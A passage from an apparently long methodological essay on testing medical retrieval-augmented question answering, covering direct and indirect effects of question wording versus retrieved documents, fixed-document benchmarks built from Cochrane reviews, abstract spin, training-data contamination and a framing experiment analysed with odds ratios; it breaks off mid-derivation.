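An interaction like this could easily arise with the amantadine question. If the original documents include the Cochrane review, its plain conclusion leaves little room for the wording to affect the generator's answer. The wording may matter more if the new documents are mostly the comparison with ondansetron and a trial of modafinil, which give the generator less guidance.

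A researcher who has all four scores can report −0.04 for the wording, −0.08 for the documents and −0.03 for the interaction. Averaging the two orders would give −0.055 for the wording and −0.095 for the documents but hide the interaction.

### The controlled direct effect

A fixed-document test measures what medical statisticians call a direct effect, which here is the effect of the wording on the score that does not pass through the documents. The documents are a mediator, which Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) define in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* as a variable on the causal path between an exposure and an outcome. Here the exposure is the wording and the outcome is the score.

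The two paths can have opposite effects. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also encourages clots, so the pill indirectly prevents some clots by preventing pregnancies. A study of the total effect could find no change in the number of clots even if the pill directly caused some. Similarly, an end-to-end test could show no change after a rewording if the retriever found better passages but the generator used them less well.

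The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the exposure while the experimenter holds the mediator at a chosen value. For a question and its documents it is

controlled direct effect at D = f(q2, D) − f(q, D)

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) points out that there are as many controlled direct effects as there are values of the mediator. In the invented example, the effect is −0.04 with one set of documents and −0.07 with the other. Pearl describes a more extreme case, in which a drug works for a patient only in combination with aspirin. A trial that kept this patient off aspirin would find no effect. Similarly, a test that always supplied one clear Cochrane review might find that wording makes no difference, but wording could still matter in a system that usually returns conflicting trials. A fixed-document result therefore applies to the documents in the test, and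 the researcher has to justify choosing them.

Igelström and colleagues warn that when exposure and mediator interact, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect leaves a remainder with no meaningful causal interpretation, so it can't be read as the effect of the search. In the example, subtracting −0.04 leaves −0.11, and subtracting −0.07 leaves −0.08. An experimenter also can't measure the search path alone by holding something else constant, because the wording reaches the generator directly whatever the documents are.

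Pearl's alternative is the natural direct effect, which holds the mediator at the value it would have had without the exposure. In a RAG system, this means giving the generator the reworded question with the documents the retriever returned for the original one. In the example, the natural direct effect is −0.04 and the matching natural indirect effect is −0.11. Igelström and colleagues define the indirect effect with the exposure already changed, so the two add up to the total effect.

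Pearl explains that measuring a natural direct effect in patients would require testing the same people with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. This is much easier with language models, because a researcher can save both lists of documents, start a new conversation for each run, and collect all four scores as often as needed. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the exposure and the mediator as two factors that an experimenter can set, as the researcher does in this test.

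Most fixed-document tests of wording do not do this. Yun and colleagues gave each pair of questions the same abstracts, which came from the trials in a Cochrane review rather than a retriever, so their design measures the controlled direct effect with the reviewers' documents. In an example like this one, that effect may differ from both −0.04 and −0.07.

### What else has to stay the same

D can vary even when the articles are the same, and any other difference in the test could be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

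| Keep the same | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Text of the documents | One condition may lose the sentence that contains the answer |
| Number of documents | Extra documents may add evidence or distract the model |
| Order of the documents | The model may use a document in one position and overlook it in another |
| Truncation | A longer prompt may lose its last documents |
| Prompt | A different instruction may change the answer by itself |
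| Model version | An update may look like an effect of the wording |
| Sampling settings | More randomness produces more differences between answers |
| Scoring | A stricter judge may make the answers look worse |

*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested four open models on 14 versions of the same documents, including selections, summaries and reformatted texts. The results depended mostly on whether the edited version still contained the answer. When it did, its wording, structure and length had limited effect. Slight differences in formatting are therefore probably less risky than shortening an abstract, which can remove the answer.

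Splitting documents into passages can also remove answers. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) asked a small, older model 500 general questions, using a program that split the texts into passages and discarded very short pieces. With passages of 80 tokens (words or parts of words), the passages no longer contained the answers to 23 questions, even before any search began. With 140 tokens, this happened for only three questions.

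Muthyam's results also show why the number of passages has to stay constant. Going from two passages to five raised the share of questions for which the search found the right source from 72.6% to 83.4%. The answers, scored by how many words they shared with the correct ones, improved from 0.510 with two passages to 0.540 with three, but fell to 0.426 with five. The model could read only 512 tokens, and prompts with five passages averaged 470, so truncation may explain part of the fall. Current models accept far longer prompts and may be less affected. Muthyam also cites the "lost in the middle" finding, that a model's use of a fact can depend on where in the prompt it appears.

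Even when the documents are fixed, models with different length limits can process them differently. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak, Lozano and colleagues gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, using full articles where available. When the text was too long for a model, they fed it in pieces and had the model revise its answer after each one. Yun and colleagues avoided this problem by using only abstracts. Their reviews average 4.9 trials, or about 1,100 words, far below the limit of any model they tested.

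Model versions are hard to control because a company can update a commercial model without renaming it. If a researcher runs the original questions in March and the reworded ones in May, an update in April will affect only the reworded ones. Running both wordings on the same day, in mixed order, mostly avoids this problem.

Temperature, the main sampling setting, controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each word. Polzak and colleagues set it to zero to make their results as repeatable as possible. Yun and colleagues kept each model's default, which is closer to what a patient would get but produces more random differences. To measure these differences, they also asked the same question twice with the same abstracts. The two answers drew the same conclusion about the treatment only about 76% of the time on average. Answers to differently worded questions would therefore often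 disagree even if the wording had no effect, so only disagreement above this baseline is evidence that wording matters.

Scoring can also differ between conditions. Yun and colleagues used one language model as the judge throughout, but worded its questions about "technical" and "plain language" answers slightly differently to match each style's vocabulary. They acknowledge that this may have affected their comparison of the two styles.

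### What the model already knows

Researchers cannot fix a model's learned knowledge the way they fix the documents. Even when the same model answers two wordings of a question, the everyday wording may lead it to rely on different things it learned in training. Two different models also differ in what they have learned, so the one that does better with a set of abstracts may use them better, or it may have learned the answer already. Polzak and colleagues supplied the original studies and withheld the Cochrane reviews, but the reviews date from 2014 to 2024, so some of the models may have trained on them.

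A run without documents helps to measure the role of learned knowledge. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model answers 100 questions once with the source abstracts and once without any documents:

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right without documents | 55 | 5 |
| Wrong without documents | 20 | 20 |

Accuracy rose from 60% without the abstracts to 75% with them. With the abstracts, the model correctly answered 20 of the 40 questions it had got wrong without them, but it got five wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The 40 questions are more informative than the 55 that the model got right both times, because those 55 cannot show whether it used the abstracts.

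The same run can show whether documents make a model less sensitive to wording. If rewording lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.60 without documents, but only from 0.80 to 0.76 with them, the documents have reduced the drop from 0.10 to 0.04.

Subtracting a model's score without documents from its score with them does not measure how much learned knowledge went into the answers with documents. The model may use its knowledge differently when it has something to read, as Xiong and colleagues suspected in the MedRAG experiments.

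Some benchmarks test models only without documents. MedREQAL has 2,786 questions based on Cochrane reviews and supplies none of the sources. Polzak and colleagues describe it as a test of recall.

### Three degrees of control

A compromise between a fixed-document test and a product in daily use is to let the retriever search for each question but keep the document collection the same.

| Design | What can differ between two wordings | What a change in the score shows |
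|---|---|---|
| Fixed documents | The question | How the generator responds to the wording |
| Fixed collection with live search | The question and the passages found | How the whole system responds, with this retriever and this collection |
| Fully live system | The question, the passages and, over time, the collection, the search software and the model | How the product behaved at the time of the test |

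MIRAGE and TREC BioGen both use fixed collections. In TREC BioGen, a biomedical evaluation, entrants search the same yearly edition of PubMed and cite articles for each sentence of an answer. Another team can repeat such a test years later because the collection does not change. The test measures the total change, f(q2, R(q2)) − f(q, R(q)), but can't separate the effect of changing the question from the effect of changing the retrieved documents without another run.

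In a fully live system, the retrieved documents depend on the date. If someone asks the original question on Monday and the reworded one on Friday, and a new amantadine trial enters PubMed in between, the difference in the answers combines the effects of the wording and the new trial. Asking both questions at the same moment reduces this problem, but no one can repeat the test later under the same conditions. However, only a live test covers everything a patient would encounter.

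Researchers can combine the designs by running a search for each wording, saving both lists of documents, and testing each wording with both lists. This fills in all four cells of the first table in this section, but it works only if researchers can put their own documents into the prompt, which a commercial product may not allow. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) studies how changes to a question affect 12 RAG systems, testing the retriever and the generator separately and together.

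### Three established designs

Researchers were testing models on fixed documents before they called these systems RAG. For PubMedQA, Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) collected articles whose titles are questions, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The model receives the question and the article's abstract without its conclusion, and has to answer yes, no or maybe from the results. In this example, 16% of patients on statins developed atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), compared with 33% of the others.

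In PubMedQA, the same scientists wrote the question and the abstract, so the document is always relevant. The answer can still be hard to work out. A person who read the abstract without its conclusion answered correctly 78.0% of the time. PubMedQA also has an easier setting in which the model receives the conclusion instead of the rest of the abstract. Comparing the two settings shows how much of the difficulty comes from interpreting results.

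MIRAGE and *SEMA-RAG* (2026) turn PubMedQA into an end-to-end test by removing the abstract. This version differs from the original in more than the search, because a retriever that searches PubMed can return the whole abstract, including the conclusion that the original test withholds. "Yes" is the correct answer to 55.2% of the labelled questions, so always answering "yes" would have beaten the 39.6% that GPT-4 scored without documents in MIRAGE.

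BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering, tests retrieval and answering separately. In phase A, systems return at most ten documents for each question, along with short extracts (snippets). In phase B, according to BioASQ's *Participants Area*, they receive only the "gold" documents and snippets, those the organisers treat as correct. All entrants answer from the same evidence, so a system with a poor retriever can still do well. The 2025 competition also had a phase in which systems answered the questions before they received the gold material. If a system's generator stays the same, comparing its answers from the two phases shows how much the gold material helps.

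The third design comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations supported by the US standards institute NIST. Its RAG track covers general questions, not medical ones. In 2024, entrants in one task received a fixed list of 100 search results for each question, while entrants in another could search the whole collection of 113.5 million passages themselves (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*).

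The 2025 track kept both tasks. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, write that the task with the supplied list "isolates the generation component by fixing retrieval". The organisers made the list by merging two retrievers' results with reciprocal rank fusion and re-ranking them with a language model. Unlike BioASQ's gold documents, the list comes from a search, so it can contain irrelevant passages and miss relevant ones. It is closer to what a generator receives in practice, but a wrong answer may again come from missing evidence.

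Supplying a list also controls less than the checklist above requires. TREC entrants build their own systems around it, so two teams with the same 100 results may use different models, prompts and numbers of passages. The evaluation can show which team's system wrote better answers from the list, but not which of these choices made the difference. The models may also draw on knowledge learned in training. The organisers of the 2024 track took its questions from Bing search logs shortly before the deadline to avoid reusing public ones, but Pradeep and colleagues note that the passages come from the public web and are probably already in the models' training data.

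## Choosing the documents to fix

Tests of medical question answering that use a fixed set of documents mostly take them from one of four sources.

| Documents | Example | What a tester can conclude | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in a Cochrane review | Yun and colleagues, Polzak and colleagues | Whether the model draws the same conclusion from the trials as the reviewers did | The reviewers read whole reports and may have had unpublished data, while the model often gets only abstracts |
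| Source abstract, from which someone wrote the question | PubMedQA | Whether the model can work out an answer that the document supports | One relevant abstract with nothing to contradict it is easier than most real search results |
| Passages that experts chose | BioASQ's gold documents | How well the model answers when the evidence is good | Experts can overlook a study, and a high score does not show how the model copes with bad passages |
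| Saved search result | The list of 100 results in the TREC RAG track | How the model copes with the mixture that a retriever returns | A wrong answer may come from missing evidence, and another retriever would have returned a different mixture |

The choice of documents can change the correct answer to a question as well as its difficulty. The 2021 amantadine trial alone supports "no better than placebo", the five trials in the Cochrane review support "the evidence is too poor to tell", and a saved search that found the favourable meta-analysis could support a cautious "yes".

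Cochrane reviews are an obvious source, because each one lists trials and gives an expert conclusion to compare with the model's answer. But turning them into a test takes a lot of filtering.

### From about 4,500 reviews to 368

Yun and colleagues needed sets of trial abstracts that they could pair with many differently worded questions. They merged two existing collections into one of about 4,500 Cochrane reviews, with the abstracts of the trials in each, and then narrowed the result in five steps.

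| What they removed | Reviews left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with fewer than 2 or more than 50 trials | 3,913 | Not stated, but a single trial leaves nothing to combine and a very long list makes a very long prompt |
| Reviews that are not about treating patients, such as those on organising health services | 3,430 | Patients would not ask about them |
| Reviews whose number of trials differed from the number in the Cochrane Library | 746 | The model might see only part of the reviewers' evidence |
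| Reviews with a missing trial abstract | 629 | The model would certainly see only part of it |
| Reviews from which a small language model could not extract one treatment and one condition | 368 | The question templates need both |

Checking the number of trials removed 78% of the remaining reviews. Even so, equal numbers don't guarantee that the trials are the same. The check may also have favoured topics on which research has stopped, because Cochrane updates many of its reviews, and if an update had added trials, the older list in the collection would no longer match. The reviews in the final set date from 1998 to 2019.

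The last step removed reviews for which Qwen3 4B, the small model that Yun and colleagues used to find the treatment and the condition, returned nothing usable. Their instructions to the model include the example of a review of how hormonal contraceptives affect blood sugar in women without diabetes. The model should return nothing for this review because there is no condition to treat, so the question "Does X work for Y?" doesn't apply. This step removed 261 reviews, though the model may have missed a valid treatment and condition in some of them. The remaining 368 reviews, including the one on amantadine, average 4.8 trials each.

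### The 75% rule in MedEvidence

To build MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 reviews, Polzak and colleagues started with a conclusion and then checked whether the available documents could support it.

They began with 6,709 Cochrane publications from January 2014 to April 2024. They discarded plans for future reviews and reviews that had found no eligible studies. They required an abstract in PubMed for every included study and allowed at most 12 references per review, partly to save the annotators time. Writing and checking one question still took about 20 minutes.

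Three annotators with some graduate education then read the main results in each review's abstract. They turned each statement that compared a treatment with a control into a question, such as whether stroke prevention is "higher, lower, or the same when comparing" one treatment with another. Each question has one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

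The annotators used the review's meta-analysis, which gives each trial a percentage weight, usually larger for a more precise result, to find the documents for a question. They kept a question only if studies with at least 75% of the total weight reported figures for both groups and some statistical detail about the difference between them, such as a p-value or a risk ratio.

One review pooled two trials of a cholera vaccine, with weights of 50.8% and 49.2%. If either trial had given no figures for cholera cases, only about half the weight would have been usable and the question would have failed. A question based on four equally weighted trials would still pass if one of them lacked figures. The most common reason for rejecting a question was that the reviewers had pooled an outcome that the trial abstracts left out or mentioned without clear numbers.

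The rule allows up to a quarter of the evidence to be missing, which can matter when a result is close. In an invented example, studies with 80% of the weight have usable numbers and an average risk ratio of 0.90, meaning that the treatment lowers the risk by 10%. The other studies have a ratio of 1.20. Meta-analysts average the logarithms:

0.8 × ln(0.90) + 0.2 × ln(1.20) = −0.048, which is a risk ratio of 0.95

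The model's documents show a 10% reduction, while the reviewers saw 5% and may have concluded that there was no difference. The model could then be marked wrong even though it read its documents correctly.

### Fixed documents can lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition of the property that the 75% rule is meant to ensure. A question and its documents have sufficient context if and only if there is some answer that is plausible given the information in the documents. That answer need not be true, so the context is still sufficient if the documents settle the question with a clear but false statement. A tester can therefore apply the definition without knowing the correct answer.

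Joren and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, apply the definition after the model matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They found that the context was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a general-knowledge dataset that supplies 20 fixed extracts with each question. FreshQA, for which people had picked web pages to support the answers, had the highest share of questions with sufficient context among the three datasets they examined.

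Correct answers don't prove that the documents were sufficient. Large models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. In some cases they had already learned the answer in training, and a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right.

Joren and colleagues count inconclusive or contradictory documents as insufficient, which fits medical evidence poorly. The five amantadine trials are inconclusive, yet "the trials don't settle this" is the right answer. A more useful test is whether the trials measured the outcome at all, and MedEvidence makes this distinction. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data and could not reach a conclusion, while "insufficient data" means that no study had the data to analyse. For "insufficient data" questions, the annotators deliberately supplied studies that miss part of the question, such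 as trials of the right treatment and control that did not report the outcome.

Yun and colleagues do not report testing whether their abstracts can answer their questions, and some of the questions probably have no answer there. One asks "Is inositol worth the money for depressive disorders?", but drug trials often do not study costs. None of the trials in a review of amifostine for dry mouth, which they use as an example elsewhere, had looked at costs or quality of life. Another question, about amantadine, ends "Will it work for me too?", but a trial gives averages for groups.

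"Is X safe?" is harder to answer than it looks. If none of the 272 patients in the five amantadine trials had a particular serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 90, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of patients. Abstracts also tend to include at most one sentence on side effects, so a model that answers "yes" may be treating missing information as evidence of safety.

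Unanswerable questions also complicate the scoring. For each review, Yun and colleagues wrote one question about a medical outcome, which their judge used to decide which conclusion an answer supported. An answer about amantadine's cost would therefore be scored by what it implied about fatigue. If both answers in a pair state that the trials did not cover costs, the judge will probably mark both as uncertain and count them as agreeing. If the model guesses instead, the two answers may differ. Such questions could therefore raise or lower the agreement rate. They don't invalidate a comparison between two wordings, since both wordings come with the same abstracts, but they make the size of the difference harder to interpret.

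Yun and colleagues could have checked this with modest effort by having a person or a model label a sample of question types as answerable or not. They used the 216 MedEvidence questions that can be answered from abstracts alone, but only to choose their judge. The other 68 questions, nearly a quarter of MedEvidence, require a full article.

### Abstracts and full articles

Pronesti, Bettencourt-Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Query-driven Document-level Scientific Evidence Extraction from Biomedical Studies*, measured what a model gains from the full article. Their dataset, CochraneForest, has 923 question-trial pairs drawn from forest plots, the charts in which reviewers show the result of each trial. For each pair, the model must decide whether the trial favours one treatment, the other or neither.

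They tested four models, now two or more years old, with different documents. In two of the conditions, a retriever searched the full text of the trial's papers. One used a plain search for the ten best passages. The other used their own method, URCA, which takes passages evenly from each paper, groups similar ones and has the model extract the relevant facts from each group before it answers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 is a better guide than accuracy here because it drops when a model does poorly on the rarer answers.

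| Model | No documents | Abstracts | Full text, plain search | Full text, URCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 46.1 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 | 60.7 | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4 | 47.5 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 62.4 |

Abstracts account for most of the improvement. A plain search of the full text did little better than abstracts, and did worse for Mistral Large. URCA scored 4.7 to 6.4 points higher than abstracts, so the full articles contained more useful evidence, but a model benefited only if the program found it. URCA's advantage in accuracy was smaller, at 0.5 to 4.7 points. Pronesti and colleagues explain that questions about a specific outcome often depend on tables and analyses that don't fit in an abstract.

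In an appendix, Polzak and colleagues compare how models do on MedEvidence when given full articles or only abstracts, with no search step. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts only, and HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, a medical model, gained 24.8 points. The strongest models usually did better with full text, which gained DeepSeek R1 4.8 points. Polzak and colleagues suggest that the weaker models could not handle long documents. HuatuoGPT-o1 70B could take only about 16,000 tokens at a time, so it often had to work through the articles in pieces.

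The comparison probably understates how much full text helps a strong model, because only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full. For the rest, the model received an abstract in both conditions. Testing a current model on abstracts alone can still show how it responds to a change in the question, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the model can match a Cochrane reviewer, who had the full articles.

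### Abstracts that oversell the result

An abstract can also present its results too favourably, which medical researchers call spin. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes several forms, such as leaving out an outcome that did not improve, drawing a conclusion that the statistics don't support, or extending a result to patients whom the trial did not include. It cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

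A breast cancer trial with 400 patients shows how subtle spin in an abstract can be. The trial compared a new treatment with an older one and measured the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio was 0.92, which slightly favours the new treatment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the new treatment may have been no better or slightly worse. The abstract's conclusion called the new treatment "at least as effective" and described the results as slightly in its favour. A neutral version of the abstract concludes that the new treatment was not more effective.

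In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 30 pairs of cancer abstracts like this one. An earlier research team had written the neutral versions for a study of cancer specialists, keeping them within 25 words of the originals and replacing the drug names with labels such as "treatment A". The labels make it harder for a model to rely on what it learned about the drug. Yun, Zhang and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for the specialists in the earlier study.

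Even the models that correctly classified more than 80% of the abstracts as containing spin or not, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 97%, were more easily swayed by spin than the specialists. When the prompt told the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average difference fell to 1.14 points.

The neutral versions sometimes contain extra facts as well as different wording. In the breast cancer example, the neutral abstract adds the death rates, which were similar in the two groups, and another outcome that did not differ. Some of the 3.38 points may therefore reflect missing evidence. However, the specialists were missing the same evidence, and it affected them much less.

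The researchers repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The average difference was smaller, at 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed the spin less thoroughly than people had. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

Fixing the documents also fixes their spin. If the abstracts for a treatment all lean towards "yes", a model may give the same favourable answer to two differently worded questions, and the test will record this as consistency. A model can also be marked wrong for following an abstract that the Cochrane reviewers did not trust. This may have happened in MedEvidence with a question about the drug methylphenidate and fatigue. The reviewers found no difference between the drug and placebo, the only source is a trial in Parkinson's disease,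 and all 24 models got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 justified its answer by noting that fatigue scores fell significantly on the drug but not on placebo. This does not establish a difference between the two groups, because one fall can be just large enough to reach significance and the other just too small.

### What the filters leave out

The filters also determine which areas of medicine a test covers. Yun and colleagues kept about 8% of the reviews they started with. CochraneForest includes 48 of the 9,301 reviews in the Cochrane database, because Pronesti and colleagues required every study to be openly available in full and at least two studies in a forest plot to disagree. MedEvidence includes 100 reviews, 1.5% of the original 6,709 publications, although the annotators did not process every eligible review.

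Polzak and colleagues acknowledge that requiring every source introduces selection bias. A review is excluded if any of its trials appeared only in a thesis, in a journal outside PubMed or in a company's files. The limit of 12 references excludes heavily studied treatments, for which the evidence is often the most contested. The annotators also discarded statements in which the reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it, because these fitted two of the five answers. Many treatments that patients ask about have this kind of evidence.

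CochraneForest is biased in the opposite direction because it contains only reviews with conflicting trials, so a model's scores on CochraneForest and MedEvidence are not comparable. Selection is less of a problem for Yun and colleagues, who compare two wordings on the same reviews. Removing reviews can't create a difference between the wordings, but the difference might be larger or smaller for the reviews they removed.

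### Reviews in the training data

The review may still be in the model's training data. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) could check this for OLMo 2 because its developers publish its training data. In *Facts Fade Fast*, they searched that data for the Cochrane reviews behind their 16,501 test questions and found all of them. The titles of older reviews appeared more often, probably because other websites had had more time to mention them.

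Vladika and colleagues also asked eight models the questions without any documents. On average, the models scored lower on recent reviews than on older ones. For 512 questions, Cochrane had changed its verdict in a later version of the review. One of these questions asks whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The evidence was insufficient in 2011, but by 2019 it pointed to a small benefit. Between 32% and 41% of the models' answers to the 512 questions matched the outdated verdict.

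Some evidence points the other way. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines, then changed the year in the question to ask about older versions. Accuracy on the older versions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones, which suggests that models retain the latest guidance better. Both findings can be true, because a model may be unable to recall what a guideline recommended in a particular year and still repeat an old conclusion as if it were current.

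Remembering a review can help a model in a fixed-document test, but remembering an outdated version may lead it to answer wrongly despite the abstracts. Accuracy on MedEvidence declined for more recent reviews, as expected if memory helped with older ones, but rose again for reviews from 2023 and 2024, which models were least likely to have seen. Polzak and colleagues think this is partly because many of the newest questions rest on stronger evidence, so publication year alone can't separate the effects of memory and question difficulty.

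*BioStudyBench* (2026) tests models on biomedical papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest training cut-off among its models. Its developers excluded 95 candidates that had come out earlier as preprints. They decided against telling models to ignore what they knew, because earlier research had found that models use that knowledge anyway. For *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of LLMs for Medical Systematic Reviews* (2023), researchers similarly chose newly published Cochrane reviews in February 2023. Any such set goes out of date when newer models train on it, so the benchmark of 9,107 Cochrane reviews in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) is designed to grow as Cochrane publishes more.

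A model may already know the answer to a question drawn from a review published after its training cut-off. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) contains 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, after the published training cut-offs of the major commercial models. The trials in those reviews are older, and 34 of the questions come from reviews with an earlier version. The earlier version reached the same conclusion for 18 of these questions and a different one for 11, while the other five were not comparable. Gumus reports results separately for these groups. The 11 questions with a changed conclusion are especially useful because a model that relies on its memory of the earlier version will get them wrong, but they are too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely.

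## Experiments that change the question and keep the documents

A patient who has heard good things about amantadine might ask "Does amantadine work for fatigue in multiple sclerosis?" A sceptical patient might ask "Does amantadine not work for fatigue in multiple sclerosis?" The trial evidence is the same, so both should get the same answer. Yun and colleagues tested whether eight language models reach the same conclusion when given both versions of a question with identical trial abstracts.

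They filled a set of templates with the treatment and condition from each of their 368 Cochrane reviews. Every template has a positive and a negative version. Five of the question types look like this:

| Question type | Positive version | Change in the negative version |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How effective is X for Y? | "ineffective" replaces "effective" |
| Efficacy | Does X work for Y? | "not work" replaces "work" |
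| Cost | Is X worth the money for Y? | "not worth" replaces "worth" |
| Family experience | Relatives had very good results with X, and the patient asks whether to expect the same | Relatives got no benefit from X, and the patient asks whether it will fail again |
| Scientific evidence | Are there scientific studies showing X is good for Y? | "harmful" replaces "good" |

Twelve templates are single questions. The other four form a conversation in which the patient keeps asking about the same treatment with the same slant. Each review therefore gives 16 pairs of questions, and the 368 reviews give 5,888.

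Yun and colleagues also wrote plain-language versions of the effectiveness and efficacy templates. A small model replaced the medical terms with words a ten-year-old would know, and the researchers corrected many of them by hand with help from a physician and a health communication expert. For example, "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "womb cancer". The researchers dropped five reviews because their terms had no simpler equivalent or the simple version was inaccurate, as with "fragile X syndrome". The other 363 reviews gave 726 more pairs, for a total of 6,614.

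### From an answer to a label

The models answered in short paragraphs, so Yun and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each answer's conclusion so that they could compare answers. For each review, a small model had already written one question comparing the treatment with its control. For amantadine, the question is whether the percentage of patients whose fatigue improves is higher, lower or the same on the drug compared with placebo. Gemini read one answer at a time and labeled its conclusion, called the evidence direction, as "higher", "lower", "same" or "uncertain".

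A favourable answer can be "higher" or "lower", depending on the outcome in the question. For steroid sprays in children with blocked noses, the question compares the severity of the blockage, so a favourable answer is labelled "lower".

Suppose a model answers the positive amantadine question with "Amantadine may bring a modest improvement, although the trials were small" and the negative question with "The trials have not shown a reliable benefit over placebo." The judge would probably label the first answer "higher" and the second "same" or "uncertain", so the pair would disagree. The agreement rate is the share of pairs in which both labels match. It treats all mismatches equally, so "same" against "uncertain" lowers the rate as much as "higher" against "lower", although a patient would hardly notice the difference between "same" and "uncertain".

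Some pairs of answers would disagree by chance even if framing had no effect, so the baseline is the agreement rate when the identical question is asked twice.

### Reading an odds ratio

Here is an invented test with 100 pairs in each condition:

| | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Odds of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical question asked twice | 80 | 20 | 80 / 20 = 4 |
| Positive and negative question | 75 | 25 | 75 / 25 = 3 |

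The agreement rate is 80% at baseline and 75% when the framing differs, so the odds of agreement are 4 and 3. The odds ratio divides the framed odds by the baseline odds, which gives 3 / 4 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that framing had no effect, and a ratio below 1 means that it lowered agreement. Here the odds fell by a quarter, while the agreement rate fell by five percentage points.

Researchers often estimate odds ratios with logistic regression, which reports the natural logarithm of the ratio as a coefficient. Here the coefficient is ln(0.75) = −0.288. Its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it, comes from the four counts:

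standard error = √(1/80 + 1/20 + 1/75 + 1/25) = 0.34

The 95% confidence interval is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.95 to 0.38. This corresponds to an odds ratio between 0.38 and 1.46, so 100 pairs are far too few to show whether framing matters.

### What framing did to the answers

Yun and colleagues found lower agreement when the framing differed, both for single questions and in conversations:

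| Technical questions | Baseline agreement (%) | Agreement with different framing (%) | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.2 | 72.0 | −0.219 | 0.80 |
| Single questions | 75.4 | 72.4 | −0.159 | 0.85 |
| Conversations | 78.4 | 70.7 | −0.404 | 0.67 |

Agreement fell for every question type, most of all for "How effective is X?" and "How ineffective is X?" Yun and colleagues suggest that these questions leave the model to weigh the evidence itself, so the wording can influence it more. Another possible reason is that "How ineffective is X?" assumes the treatment is ineffective, and a model may accept this without checking.

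Yun and colleagues had expected framing to matter more in plain language, but found no sign of it. Agreement on the plain-language questions fell from 75.5% to 71.9%, and on the technical versions of the same two templates from 76.1% to 71.5%. The interaction between framing and style had a coefficient of 0.031 with a standard error of 0.045, which is well within chance. They think the shared abstracts may explain this, since both kinds of question came with the same technical text. Some simplified questions may also make sense only alongside the abstracts. In one example the researchers gave the simplifying model, "amifostine" becomes "medicine", and a reader needs to see the accompanying trials to know which medicine "Does medicine work for dry mouth?" refers to.

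Yun and colleagues also compared the paired answers by word overlap and vector similarity, and these measures barely detected the framing effect. As with ROUGE-L, two answers can score as nearly the same and still reach opposite conclusions. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a vector similarity of 0.94 to 0.97, out of a maximum of 1, among ten answers to the same question, and concludes that the answers differ in phrasing but hardly in meaning. The result from Yun and colleagues makes that conclusion doubtful. *Evaluating Safety of Large Language Models for Patient-facing Medical Question Answering*, which tested eight models with rephrased patient questions, also found only a weak correlation between standard automatic scores and human ratings.

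### Most of the disagreement is there without framing

When the same question about a treatment was asked twice, the judge labeled the two answers' conclusions as different 23.8% of the time. For oppositely framed questions, the rate was 28.0%, so about 85% of the disagreement between framed pairs would have occurred without the change in framing.

It would be wrong to conclude that framing matters only a little. The gap between the two agreement rates understates how far the answers moved. To see why, suppose that only two conclusions are possible, "works" and "doesn't work". The model concludes "works" with probability p after the positive question and q after the negative one. Two answers to the positive question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An answer to each question agrees with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the baseline repeats the positive and the negative question equally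 often, the algebra simplifies to

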